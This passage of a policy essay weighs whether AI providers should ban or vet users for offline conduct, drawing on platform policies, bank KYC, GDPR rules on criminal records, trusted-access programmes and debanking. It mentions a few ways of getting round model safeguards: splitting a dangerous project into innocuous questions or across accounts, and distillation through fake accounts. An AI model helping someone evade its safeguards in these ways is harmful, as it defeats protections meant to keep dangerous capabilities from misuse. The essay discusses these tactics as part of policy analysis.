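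Patreon, where fans pay artists and writers, considers what a person with a criminal past wants to do on the site. Its *Announcing our new creator policy engagement program* (2021) proposed to admit people with criminal records who had made restitution, as long as their projects were not tied to the crime. Some users objected that this would exclude people whose work is about their past. One, who was sixteen years sober and ran a recovery community, said that many people who do recovery work have criminal records. Patreon says it made the rule more inclusive as a result.

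Meta's policy is much wider. *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026, says that the company bans people and groups for behaviour "both online and offline", above all their ties to violence. Meta keeps the names secret, partly so that those listed cannot work around the ban. The Intercept (2023) described a list of thousands of people and groups that included rebel armies and musical acts, and reported that Meta had conceded internally that the policy censored more speech than it intended. That admission shows how far a policy about terrorists can spread when outsiders can't inspect the list, but it doesn't show that Meta banned the wrong people, because it was about posts mentioning the listed groups.

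### From protecting a community to withholding a capability

Twitch wants to keep dangerous people away from its other users, while an AI provider mostly worries about what they could do with its model, so different acts belong on its list. For instance, Twitch's examples do not include breaking into computer networks, but a convicted ransomware author could gain a great deal from a model that writes code.

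An AI provider could sensibly limit exclusion to acts that its model would make easier to repeat and that its ordinary checks on use would probably miss. If the checks would catch the misuse anyway, excluding the person adds little.

A **convicted bomb-maker** easily passes the first part. A model that knows chemistry and electronics could help him build a better device, and his conviction shows that he was once willing to use one. The second part is less clear. Providers already try to block instructions for explosives for all users, so knowing about his past only helps with requests that look innocent, such as a question about a timer circuit, which most people ask for harmless reasons. The provider could borrow Patreon's approach and restrict only the uses related to his crime. It could apply stricter filters on chemistry and electronics and deny him the specialist capabilities that some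 providers give vetted users, while still letting him write job applications. He might evade the filters by splitting a project into small, ordinary questions. A full ban is easier to defend if the conviction is recent or there is evidence that he still wants to bomb someone.

**A conviction for domestic violence** is not among Twitch's examples unless it involved a killing or a sexual assault, though Discord's wording seems to cover it. An abuser can do harm with a model's ordinary skills and needs no rare knowledge from it. He might use it to search, to find clues about a location in a photograph, or to write forty messages that each sound reasonable. The provider can't block those skills without making the product useless to him, so the kind of partial restriction that suits the bomb-maker would fail.

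Although that seems to favour a ban, "domestic violence" covers both a man who shoved his wife once fifteen years ago and a man who left prison last week and is looking for her, and a provider can't tell from the label alone which of them it is dealing with. A current court order forbidding contact is much better evidence of present danger than an old conviction. I would treat a breach of such an order, or a proved threat, as grounds for suspension. Otherwise, the closer review described in the previous section looks sufficient.

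Twitch would exclude a member of a lawful extremist group if it regarded the organisation as a known hate group. Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals* goes further in one respect, covering groups that prepare or advocate future violence but "have not necessarily engaged in violence to date". There is a case for this on a social network, where members recruit and other users have to put up with them. A member talking privately to Claude recruits nobody there. He could use it to write propaganda, but the provider can see that and judge it under its ordinary rules. His membership also doesn't prove that he has done anything himself, and somebody at the company would have to decide which movements count as extremist. Membership therefore fails the test, but if he has helped to plan an attack, that act belongs on the list, whatever group he is in.

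### How much proof

A conviction is the best evidence a provider is likely to get, but it may come years after the crime, and many crimes never lead to one. Some courts also convict people for things that most of the world would not call crimes. A provider with customers in a hundred countries would have to decide which courts to trust, so that it did not exclude, for example, a journalist whom a dictatorship had convicted of "terrorism".

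A criminal charge shows that a prosecutor thinks the case is strong, but no court has tested it yet. It can justify a temporary restriction that is lifted if the person is acquitted. Twitch treats police action as one input when it weighs an accusation. In 2022, Discord announced that it would also accept press coverage by a "reputable journalistic source". This is quicker than waiting for a trial, but it relies on a reporter rather than a court to establish what happened.

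How sure a provider should be before banning someone depends on how it weighs a wrongful ban against leaving a guilty person with access. If it considers them equally bad, it should ban whenever guilt is more likely than not, which is Twitch's standard. In 100 cases that each had a 60 per cent chance of being true, it would then ban about 40 innocent people. If it considers a wrongful ban four times as bad, it should wait until it is 80 per cent sure.

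Because this arithmetic lowers the threshold as the feared harm grows, a provider would need the least proof for the gravest accusations, which also do the most damage to an innocent person. The provider can avoid this by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A credible but unproved report that someone is building a bomb justifies calling the police and reviewing the account closely that day, but a lasting ban can wait for better proof.

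Besides proving the act, the provider has to show that the customer is the person who did it, which Discord rightly makes a separate test. A name and an email address often won't be enough to establish this. Even a proven crime may be weak evidence of what someone will do with a model. How strong the evidence is depends heavily on base rates, which are discussed later.

### How long an exclusion should last

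Marinett observes that deleting a hateful post directly reduces the harm, whereas a ban for abuse outside the site comes after the harm is done. The justification for such a ban therefore looks more like that of criminal punishment, which is to deter others, condemn the act, or prevent a repeat. The first two are weak reasons for an AI provider to ban someone, because its bans are mostly private and the courts already punish and condemn. If it excludes people to prevent a repeat, the exclusion should end once the danger has passed.

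Discord gives the clearest figure, saying it may decline to act on behaviour from more than five years ago. It also considers whether the person has served a sentence or gone through credible rehabilitation, whether the behaviour is happening on Discord, and whether a material risk of physical harm remains. The five years run from the act, so a bomber who spends ten years in prison passes that mark before his release. It would make more sense for an AI provider to start counting on release, because until then he has had little chance to show how he behaves when free.

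Twitch sets no fixed length for its bans. It may readmit someone if the offence lies in the distant past, the person has been through a trusted rehabilitation process such as a prison sentence, and its investigation finds no clear and present danger. For "particularly egregious offenses" that pose a physical risk, it allows no appeal, however much time has passed. Refusing all appeals may be defensible when the worry is a predator meeting teenagers, but it is harder to defend for an AI account, where the provider can withhold a particular capability and leave the rest available.

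People who leave violent movements also need a way to regain access. Patreon (2022) asks how long ago they renounced the group, whether they also gave up its ideology, and what they now want to fund. The question about ideology makes sense for Patreon because it helps people publish, but an AI provider has less reason to ask what former members believe, as long as they have stopped helping with violence.

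### Criminal records in Europe

Criminal convictions are the best evidence that someone committed a grave act, but European law makes them the hardest evidence to use. The EU's main privacy law is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 10 lets organisations process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. It also requires any comprehensive register of convictions to be kept under official control, so OpenAI could not simply compile its own file of European offenders.

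Courts and regulators have read the rule broadly. In a Latvian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it covers even penalty points for traffic offences. Hogan Lovells' *Criminal background checks in Spain* describes a €2 million fine on a transport company that required freelance drivers to provide certificates showing they had no criminal record. Enforcement Tracker identifies the company as Amazon Road Transport Spain and dates the fine to February 2022. The Spanish regulator decided that a clean certificate counts as criminal-record data, as does a person's own statement that they have no record. Consent does not lift the ban in Spain. A sign-up checkbox stating "I have never been convicted of a terrorist offence" would therefore probably be unlawful there unless a statute allowed it.

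Buying the information has also become riskier. A Swedish company sells access to a database where customers can look people up and read their criminal convictions. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (July 9, 2026), putting such judgments online for payment does not in principle count as journalism, so the seller cannot avoid the GDPR's safeguards by calling it that.

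Irish law is more permissive. The Law Reform Commission's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), an updated text of the Irish statute, permits the processing of criminal data either with explicit consent, unless another law forbids it, or where processing is necessary to prevent injury to another person. If a frightened former wife sent a provider a copy of a threat and a court order, the provider could plausibly rely on the second ground, but it would struggle to show that checking every subscriber was necessary. Acting on rumours instead of convictions would not avoid the rule, because it also covers alleged offences. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly breaks it faces up to five years in prison.

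## The case for checking identity and matching access to trust

European law makes it hard for a provider to check every subscriber's criminal record, but most subscribers never ask for anything dangerous. Supporters of the third position would let anyone use an ordinary model with little more than an email address. Someone who wanted help breaking into computer networks or altering viruses would first have to show who they were, and the provider would consider what they had done elsewhere only after that check.

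Matching access to trust makes mistakes less harmful than they are with a ban. An applicant who is wrongly refused extra capabilities keeps the access other customers have. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for instance, rejected applicants can keep using the generally available models and may reapply after seven days. Supporters can therefore tolerate more wrongful refusals than wrongful bans. They can also ask the applicant to supply the evidence, so the provider doesn't have to look for it.

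### How banks check their customers

The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to find out who their customers are. American banks do this mainly under the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress strengthened with the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001. The process has roughly six steps, and an AI provider could copy each one.

1. *Identification.* The bank asks a new customer for a name, address and date of birth, and asks a company who owns it. An AI provider often has only an email address and payment details, so it would need to ask for the rest.
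2. *Verification.* The bank checks the answers against a passport or a company register. An AI provider can ask for a photo of the passport and a live selfie, to see whether the person holding the phone is the person in the document.
3. *Sanctions screening.* The bank compares the name with government lists of people it may not serve. Outside conduct first enters here, because governments list many people for things they did. AI providers already exclude listed people, but they can't screen a name they don't have.
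4. *Risk rating.* The bank estimates how likely the customer is to launder money and investigates the riskier ones further. Its staff may search the news for reports of fraud or corruption, so outside conduct matters most at this step. An AI provider could look at an applicant's job, employer and record, and then decide which capabilities to unlock.
5. *Continued monitoring.* The bank watches for payments that don't fit what it knows. If a village baker suddenly receives $400,000 from abroad, somebody should ask why. An AI provider could likewise ask why a hospital's security team had started testing a bank's network.
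6. *Reporting.* The bank reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. AI providers have much more freedom to decide what to tell the authorities.

A provider could take the first three steps and learn almost nothing about a customer's past conduct. Anthropic could confirm that a subscriber is named Daniel Weber without finding out whether he has ever hacked anyone. It would have to decide to look him up, and most of the argument about outside conduct concerns that decision.

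### From computing power to models

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed applying the banks' know-your-customer method to companies that rent out computing power. Microsoft had already called for something similar. At the time, American export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips by renting them from a cloud provider. No American rule required the provider to check who the customer was.

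Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, so that the proposal would cover only a handful of projects. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could work out a customer's total use without looking at the customer's data. Once a customer approached the threshold, the cloud company would verify the business, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls it or owns at least 25 per cent. It would then report to the government any customers that matched a high-risk profile.

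Egan and Heim suggested that such a profile might include presence on a sanctions list, unclear funding, directors affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern", or internet traffic from such a country. Most of these facts concern a customer's status and connections, so a company that had done nothing wrong might match the profile because of its directors' affiliations. A founder's fraud conviction would not count toward a match.

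The scheme covered training models, and the paper left open how to govern their use. It also conceded that some less advanced models, trained with far less computing power, already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. The threshold is poorly suited to governing people who use a finished model. Training a frontier model takes months and a large, noticeable amount of money, but a single answer about a pathogen costs a few cents. A provider has to set its threshold by what the customer asks the model to do, so someone must first determine which capabilities are dangerous.

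The US government tried to require part of this by law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report training runs by those customers that could produce models useful for serious cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on an earlier order that Trump signed in January 2021.

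Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, proposed restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses, alongside monitoring and training the model to refuse. A government laboratory might then get help with a pathogen that the model would refuse to discuss with an anonymous user. The provider would not have to decide who deserves access to AI in general, since everyone else would keep the restricted version.

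### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic now sells its strongest models on this principle. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which blocks or limits risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos does more of that work, and Anthropic offers it only to customers it has vetted through its trusted access programmes for security and the life sciences.

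The Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026. These levels also apply to recent Opus and Sonnet models, which Anthropic otherwise sells with stricter safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
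| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

An independent bug hunter who wants Defense Access must have a paid plan, show a government photo ID, describe her work and accept the terms. She may also have to take a selfie. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it uses certain protections against account theft. Approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that wants to use its access for clients must apply again for each service it offers.

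The higher levels require evidence of a professional record. An established testing firm can show recent public credit for finding a vulnerability or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation together with the US government.

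Anthropic already judges people partly by what they do outside Claude, but mostly in their favour. A conference talk or a client's reference helps a company get access. Anthropic's published requirements for individuals do not mention criminal records. Companies applying for the two higher levels must confirm that they have background checks in place. The employer runs these checks and must follow local law on criminal records, and Anthropic doesn't need to see the records.

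This division of labour lets an employer judge an old offence in context. Kevin Mitnick spent about five years in prison for hacking and later ran a company that tested its clients' security. A rule that excluded convicted hackers from advanced security tools would have excluded him, even though by then he had clients who could vouch for his work. An independent researcher with the same past has no employer to make that judgement, so under the published rules she might get Defense Access without anyone asking about her conviction.

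After approving customers, Anthropic relies on monitoring how they use its service. It normally requires customers of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden at every level of access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees "activity that violates our policies", which most naturally means activity on Claude. So although the programme uses outside facts to decide whom to admit, whether customers keep their access depends mainly on how they use the service.

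The Life Sciences Verification Program is newer, and Anthropic has said less about it. Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but didn't say how many. Participants can use Mythos for professional research and development in biology, with its other safeguards still in place. Life scientists can now apply. At the launch of Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic offered the model only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad.

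The government can also shut off access altogether. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable because of export controls, then restored it for a set of American organisations after the government approved. Vetted customers lost the model even though they had done nothing wrong.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on April 30, two weeks after Anthropic's cyber programme opened. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the successor model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was also available only to vetted security companies and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber can analyse large codebases, confirm likely vulnerabilities, and develop and test patches.

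The June update of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent. Because the difference is small, much of what a vetted customer gains is presumably permission to use abilities the ordinary model already has. A criminal who got around the ordinary model's safeguards would therefore get most of the same help without applying for access.

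OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before giving them a less restricted version of its services. An independent biologist can't apply, although an independent security researcher can apply to Anthropic's cyber programme. This may be because a laboratory has physical safety controls that a provider can assess, while much security work needs only a laptop.

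OpenAI also uses identity checks outside these specialist programmes. In April 2025 it introduced a "Verified Organization" status for developers, which required a government ID from a supported country and gave them access to some of its more advanced models. That same month, Google first offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental model for security analysts, free to organisations and professionals it chose for research.

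These programmes give AI companies influence over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also need access to the best models. Suppose two firms bid to test a bank's defences, and only one has Red Team Access. The other may lose the contract even if its staff are better, and its customers will not know whether Anthropic doubted its honesty or had a backlog. Published criteria reduce this problem because a firm can at least see that it needs two certified testers.

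### Delays and missing documents

AppSec Santa describes a block on Claude in the morning and approval that afternoon. Other applicants wait longer because demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. A tester whose client report is due in ten days will have to work without the extra capabilities.

Biologists have had a harder time getting access. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash when Fable 5 came out and researchers learned that Anthropic would pass questions in some areas, including biology and chemistry, to an earlier Opus model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered discounts and free credits but still limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models. A cancer researcher could therefore get a grant to use Claude but not be able to use Anthropic's best generally available model for her own subject.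 OpenAI also concedes that its usual safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Supporters would blame the safeguards for this and see verification as the remedy. When Anthropic first widened access to Mythos, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Without vetting some people, it would have had to keep the model from nearly everyone. Better filters have since reduced the need for vetting. Anthropic reports that its newer biology safeguards interrupt harmless elementary and medical questions 85 per cent less often than those released with Fable 5. With Fable 5.1, it also began letting all customers search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them.

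Verification could also help people like log4j, the researcher whom OpenAI banned while he was taking apart his own television. A filter that checks only his prompts may flag him as a criminal, but a reviewer who knows his profession and previous work has a reason to doubt that result. However, Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block work their access level allows.

Some people would fail an identity check whatever their profession, because they lack acceptable documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries as acceptable. The company refuses expired or damaged documents, scans, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs, including driving licences stored on a phone. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely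 to request permission to write exploits with AI, so the harm is small if providers check only specialists. Requiring a passport for ordinary access would do much more harm.

Anthropic may also ask users who are not specialists to verify their identity. The same page says that users may see a request during routine "platform integrity checks" or other safety and compliance measures. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes the company as saying this would happen in a "small number of cases". People who fail get several attempts and can then ask staff for help. Supporters of matching access to trust need a firm limit on these checks, because they have promised to keep ordinary access open.

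### Passports in someone else's database

Anthropic's checks go through Persona, a company that collects the ID and selfie and holds them on its own systems. Anthropic can view the records there when needed, such as to review an appeal, but says it does not copy or store the images. It also promises not to train models on them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users were still worried about storage and other uses.

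An outside company can probably protect passports better than a small AI startup could, but it also holds data on many firms' customers in one place. Biometric Update notes that Persona supplies age checks for ChatGPT and estimates ages from faces for the game platform Roblox, so a serious breach could affect people who have never used Claude. In October 2025, Discord said that attackers might have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 of its users through an outside customer support company. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age, and they can't change the faces and dates of birth shown on their IDs.

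The other danger is that a company will collect an ID for one purpose and use it for another. Once Anthropic knows a subscriber's legal name, it could easily search for that name in court records and newspapers. Anthropic says it uses verification data "only" to confirm who people are, although it also mentions its legal and safety obligations on the same page. If Anthropic keeps to the narrower promise, it can't run a background check on everyone who shows a passport. A provider that wanted to consider outside conduct would have to say so before asking for ID, and it could limit the search to applicants for its most dangerous capabilities.

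### What banks get for the money

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. These figures cover much more than identity checks, but they show how large such a system can become.

In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the world's money laundering controls affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered. His estimate counts money the authorities recover, so it leaves out an unknown number of crimes that people never attempted because they expected the bank to notice. Even so, deterrence would have to be very large to close that gap.

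The early history of the Bank Secrecy Act also shows why the amount of paperwork is a bad measure of success. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored them. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split larger sums between accounts or days, which is known as structuring. Others hid behind shell companies. An AI provider's customer could similarly divide a project among several accounts, or set up a small company with a respectable website.

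Supporters can fairly reply that their plan would cost much less because they want to check far fewer people. If a check costs $5, checking 500 million users costs $2.5 billion, while checking 100,000 specialists costs $500,000. The misuse these checks prevent could also be much worse than a typical case of money laundering. But this reply works only for dangerous capabilities that few people need. Anthropic describes rivals using thousands of fake accounts to copy a model's abilities, a practice called distillation. Checking only specialists would not stop this, because the fake accounts can use the ordinary model. To make the fake accounts expensive, Anthropic would have to check many ordinary customers too.

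Nobody has published comparable figures for the AI programmes, such as how many criminals they turned away or how often approved users misused a model, so supporters have to argue from the programmes' design. A passport check will stop a careless fraudster and make it harder for a banned user to return, but a patient criminal can pay someone with a clean record to apply or try to steal an approved user's password. Anthropic seems to take theft seriously, since from December 15, 2026 even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived access keys.

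Providers can sometimes avoid the identity question by selling the result of a dangerous capability instead of the capability itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest risk comes when a user can steer the model directly. The company's product Claude Security therefore uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't tell Mythos to write an attack. A hospital can use Claude Security without a certified tester on its staff, though a list of flaws could still help someone who had stolen the code.

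### Proving a fact without giving a name

Many people have good reasons not to give an AI company their name. A journalist may be working on a leak, and a security researcher may publish under a pseudonym because criminals have threatened her. Verification need not reveal their names to the public, but it creates a record that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Anthropic says it will share identity data when valid legal process requires it.

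Cryptography offers a partial solution. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes how someone could prove to a website that they are a real person without identifying themselves. A trusted body, such as a government, first checks the person and puts a digital credential on their phone. When they sign up for a service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing anything else.

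The phone also gives each service a different pseudonym, which stays the same whenever that person returns. If OpenAI banned the pseudonym, its owner could not use the same credential to open a second account, and OpenAI would still not know his name. OpenAI and Anthropic also could not compare their pseudonyms to find out that they shared a customer. Providers could thus make bans harder to evade without building a database of passports, as long as the issuer gave each person only one credential and people did not sell theirs.

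However, a provider that doesn't know a customer's name can't look up their past. If it wants to consider outside conduct, it needs someone else to vouch for the customer's conduct. A university could issue a credential showing that its holder works in an approved laboratory, and a professional body could do the same for certified penetration testers. Both would fit easily into present programmes, which already ask for this kind of evidence.

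A credential showing that someone has no conviction for computer crime would be harder to introduce. Only the state could issue it reliably, and holders would have to trust the state not to track where they used it. The credential might also be unlawful in Spain, where even a certificate showing no convictions counts as criminal-record data, and a mathematical proof of the same fact probably would too.

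## The case for treating access as an essential service

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects from its cyber programme can still use ordinary Claude, but only because Anthropic allows it. Supporters of the fourth position want providers to have a duty to allow such access. They argue that if a handful of companies control tools that people need for work and study, none of those companies should exclude anyone for outside conduct unless a court or a statute requires it. A provider could still ban a customer who used its model to write ransomware.

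Treating access as an essential service leads in most cases to the same decision as judging only use of the service, but for a different reason. The use-only view is based on how badly companies judge events they did not witness, while the essential-service view is based on how much power they have and so would bind even a company that judged well. The essential-service view also allows for exclusions that a court has decided. Suppose a judge releases a convicted bomb-maker on condition that he stay off AI models for five years. Under the essential-service view, the provider should close his account because a court has heard him and set the limit, whereas under the use-only view it has no reason of its own to do so.

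### Few providers

In late 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received nearly nine-tenths of business spending on language model APIs. The estimate is only a rough guide because it is a year old and Menlo has a stake in Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in a Fortune article on the feud between Anthropic and OpenAI, suggested that the future of AI safety may depend on how a few powerful players handle competition and geopolitics. The same few companies would decide who may use the best models.

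Customers still have some choice among three companies. A customer banned by Anthropic can sign up with Google the same afternoon, so the harm from a single ban comes largely from losing what they had set up with the old provider. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off the company Belo one Friday in April. Sixty employees lost the integrations, saved skills and conversation histories they relied on for their daily work, and the only way to appeal was a Google Form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. If each employee lost half a working day, Belo lost about 240 hours of work.

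Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, concluded that nobody should rely on a single provider. A company can follow that advice by paying for two services and duplicating some of its work, but a student with one cheap subscription may not be able to. Outside conduct played no reported part in Belo's ban, so the case is evidence only of how losing access affects users. It also falls well short of showing that AI is as necessary as electricity. A person without a bank account may have trouble receiving wages or paying rent, and there is much less evidence that people without a frontier model face similar trouble in ordinary life.

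### Why banks close accounts

Supporters of the essential-service view often point to "debanking", in which a bank suddenly closes a customer's account, often without explanation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 8,056 complaints about improper closures in three years, and another 3,899 from people who could not open an account, according to a Senate Banking Committee memo. The number of people affected is probably much higher, since few people complain to a regulator.

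*Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Reuters searched 8,361 detailed complaints about closed bank accounts going back to 2012. Only 35, about 0.4 per cent, contained the word "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", and none of those 35 customers offered proof of bias. The search would have missed complaints that used words such as "Muslim" or "gun shop" instead. Brian Knight, a lawyer at the Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group, pointed out that customers can't complain about a motive the bank never told them.

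British figures look similar. *UK Payment Accounts*, a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, used data from 34 firms. They reported four cases in which a customer's opinions were the reason for a decision about their account, plus four complaints alleging the same. When the FCA returned to the subject in 2024, the most common reasons by far were still dormant accounts and suspected financial crime. The firms were reporting on themselves, though, and may have left out cases. When the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023, its discussion of his views became public only because he used data protection law to obtain its file on him.

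The Cato Institute blames most account closures on government pressure. A bank can be fined hundreds of millions of dollars for keeping a money launderer but loses only one customer by dropping an innocent person. A bank may also close an account after several reports of suspicious activity, such as payments just under the $10,000 threshold, and it is illegal for the bank to tell the customer about those reports. Cato also cites reports that Muslims are more than twice as likely as the general public to have trouble with financial institutions. It suspects the cause is geography, because banks flag money sent to relatives in certain countries. If so, the rules can burden a religious group even when nobody at the bank dislikes it.

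Banks' internal records contain more evidence of political judgement than the complaints do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest. Its preliminary report, OCC (2025), describes policies that come close to a rule about outside conduct. One bank thought clients "previously or currently subject to negative media and/or controversy" might need extra review. Lines of business at another gave extra review to customers who had experienced strikes or demonstrations.

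The final report came out in October 2026. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC refused a credit line to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away both a gun rights organisation and groups that supported abortion rights. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined to serve a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to its politics from internal records. Not every suspicious case turned out to be a political refusal. TD Bank worried about the views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that wanted a pandemic loan, but the group withdrew because it didn't qualify.

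The OCC could not say how common such refusals were. The named cases mostly involve companies and campaign groups, while the Reuters count covers personal accounts. Political refusals may therefore be rare among ordinary customers but more common among organisations that attract publicity. An AI provider with similar incentives would probably treat a controversial business customer more harshly than an unknown subscriber.

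### The fair banking order

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025). It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting a customer's services because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank disfavours for political reasons. Under the order, banks should make these decisions through "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". The order gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, from their guidance as far as the law allowed. It also required the Small Business Administration to have its lenders look for customers they had wrongly dropped and make reasonable efforts to reinstate them.

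It covers more kinds of institutions than a fair-access rule from the end of Trump's first term, which the Biden administration put on hold (Covington, 2025). But it gives customers no right they can enforce in court.

The main regulation that followed restricts regulators. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026) that the final rule of April 7, 2026 removed reputation risk as a basis for government action. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that examiners may no longer press a bank to drop someone over political views, protected speech or lawful but unpopular business, or pursue the same concern under another name. A bank that drops a customer on its own initiative because it finds them embarrassing does not break this rule. After the October report, Gould said he was considering further changes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has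 also promised a crackdown, which may test the limits of its authority, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

Critics think the campaign is itself political, and experts in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives behind the October findings. Banking Dive reported that Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, had called the preliminary report a "nothing burger" because it showed only extra review of some customers and the banks' conduct was legal. The later cases show that several banks did refuse people, but not that they broke the law. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted that the preliminary report left out regulators' own part in pushing banks to drop customers. Before that report came out, Gould had said that the OCC was examining its own role, according to American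 Banker's *Gould focuses on OCC role in debanking fracas*.

Britain has gone further towards a duty to serve. Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* reports that banks must give at least 90 days' notice and a written explanation before closing an account if the contract was agreed on or after April 28, 2026. The minimum notice does not apply if the bank suspects that the customer is using the account for crime. Financial Institutions News reports that the nine largest providers of current accounts must already offer basic accounts to legal residents.

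### How far the comparison goes

Banks and AI providers face similar incentives. A provider that keeps a future murderer as a customer can expect lawsuits and front-page stories, while an innocent person it bans will usually go elsewhere. Both also rely on automated alerts and so punish unusual behaviour. Anthropic's consumer contract forbids customers to cause "reputational harms", a concept close to one that American regulators have just dropped from bank supervision.

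AI providers have less excuse than banks for not explaining why they close accounts. No general rule like the bank secrecy rule stops OpenAI from telling a customer the reason, although a particular investigation might. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* quotes an expert who says that bank customers have no way to appeal a closure. The larger AI companies at least offer an appeal form, and European law gives many users further procedural rights.

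But a state can ask more of banks than of AI companies because it gives banks more privileges. American banks get a licence, insured deposits and access to the central bank's payment system, while an AI company mostly gets the same treatment as any other software firm. Customers who lose an AI account can also turn to open-weight models, whereas people who lose a bank account have no real equivalent.

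Bank accounts and frontier models also differ in how much harm one customer could do with them. A basic bank account lets a dangerous person pay rent and perhaps buy some chemicals, but a frontier model might help them work out how to use those chemicals to hurt people. An unlimited duty to serve is therefore hard to defend, but the British basic account suggests a narrower one. Current account providers don't have to offer everyone an overdraft. Similarly, AI providers could have a duty to offer people an ordinary model with its usual safeguards, but remain free to refuse them capabilities reserved for vetted users.

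### What American law lets a company refuse

In the United States, a company that closes someone's account usually hasn't violated their right to free speech, though people who lose accounts often say it has. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 2019 to a nonprofit that ran public-access television channels in Manhattan, holding that a private body does not become part of the state simply by giving others a place to speak.

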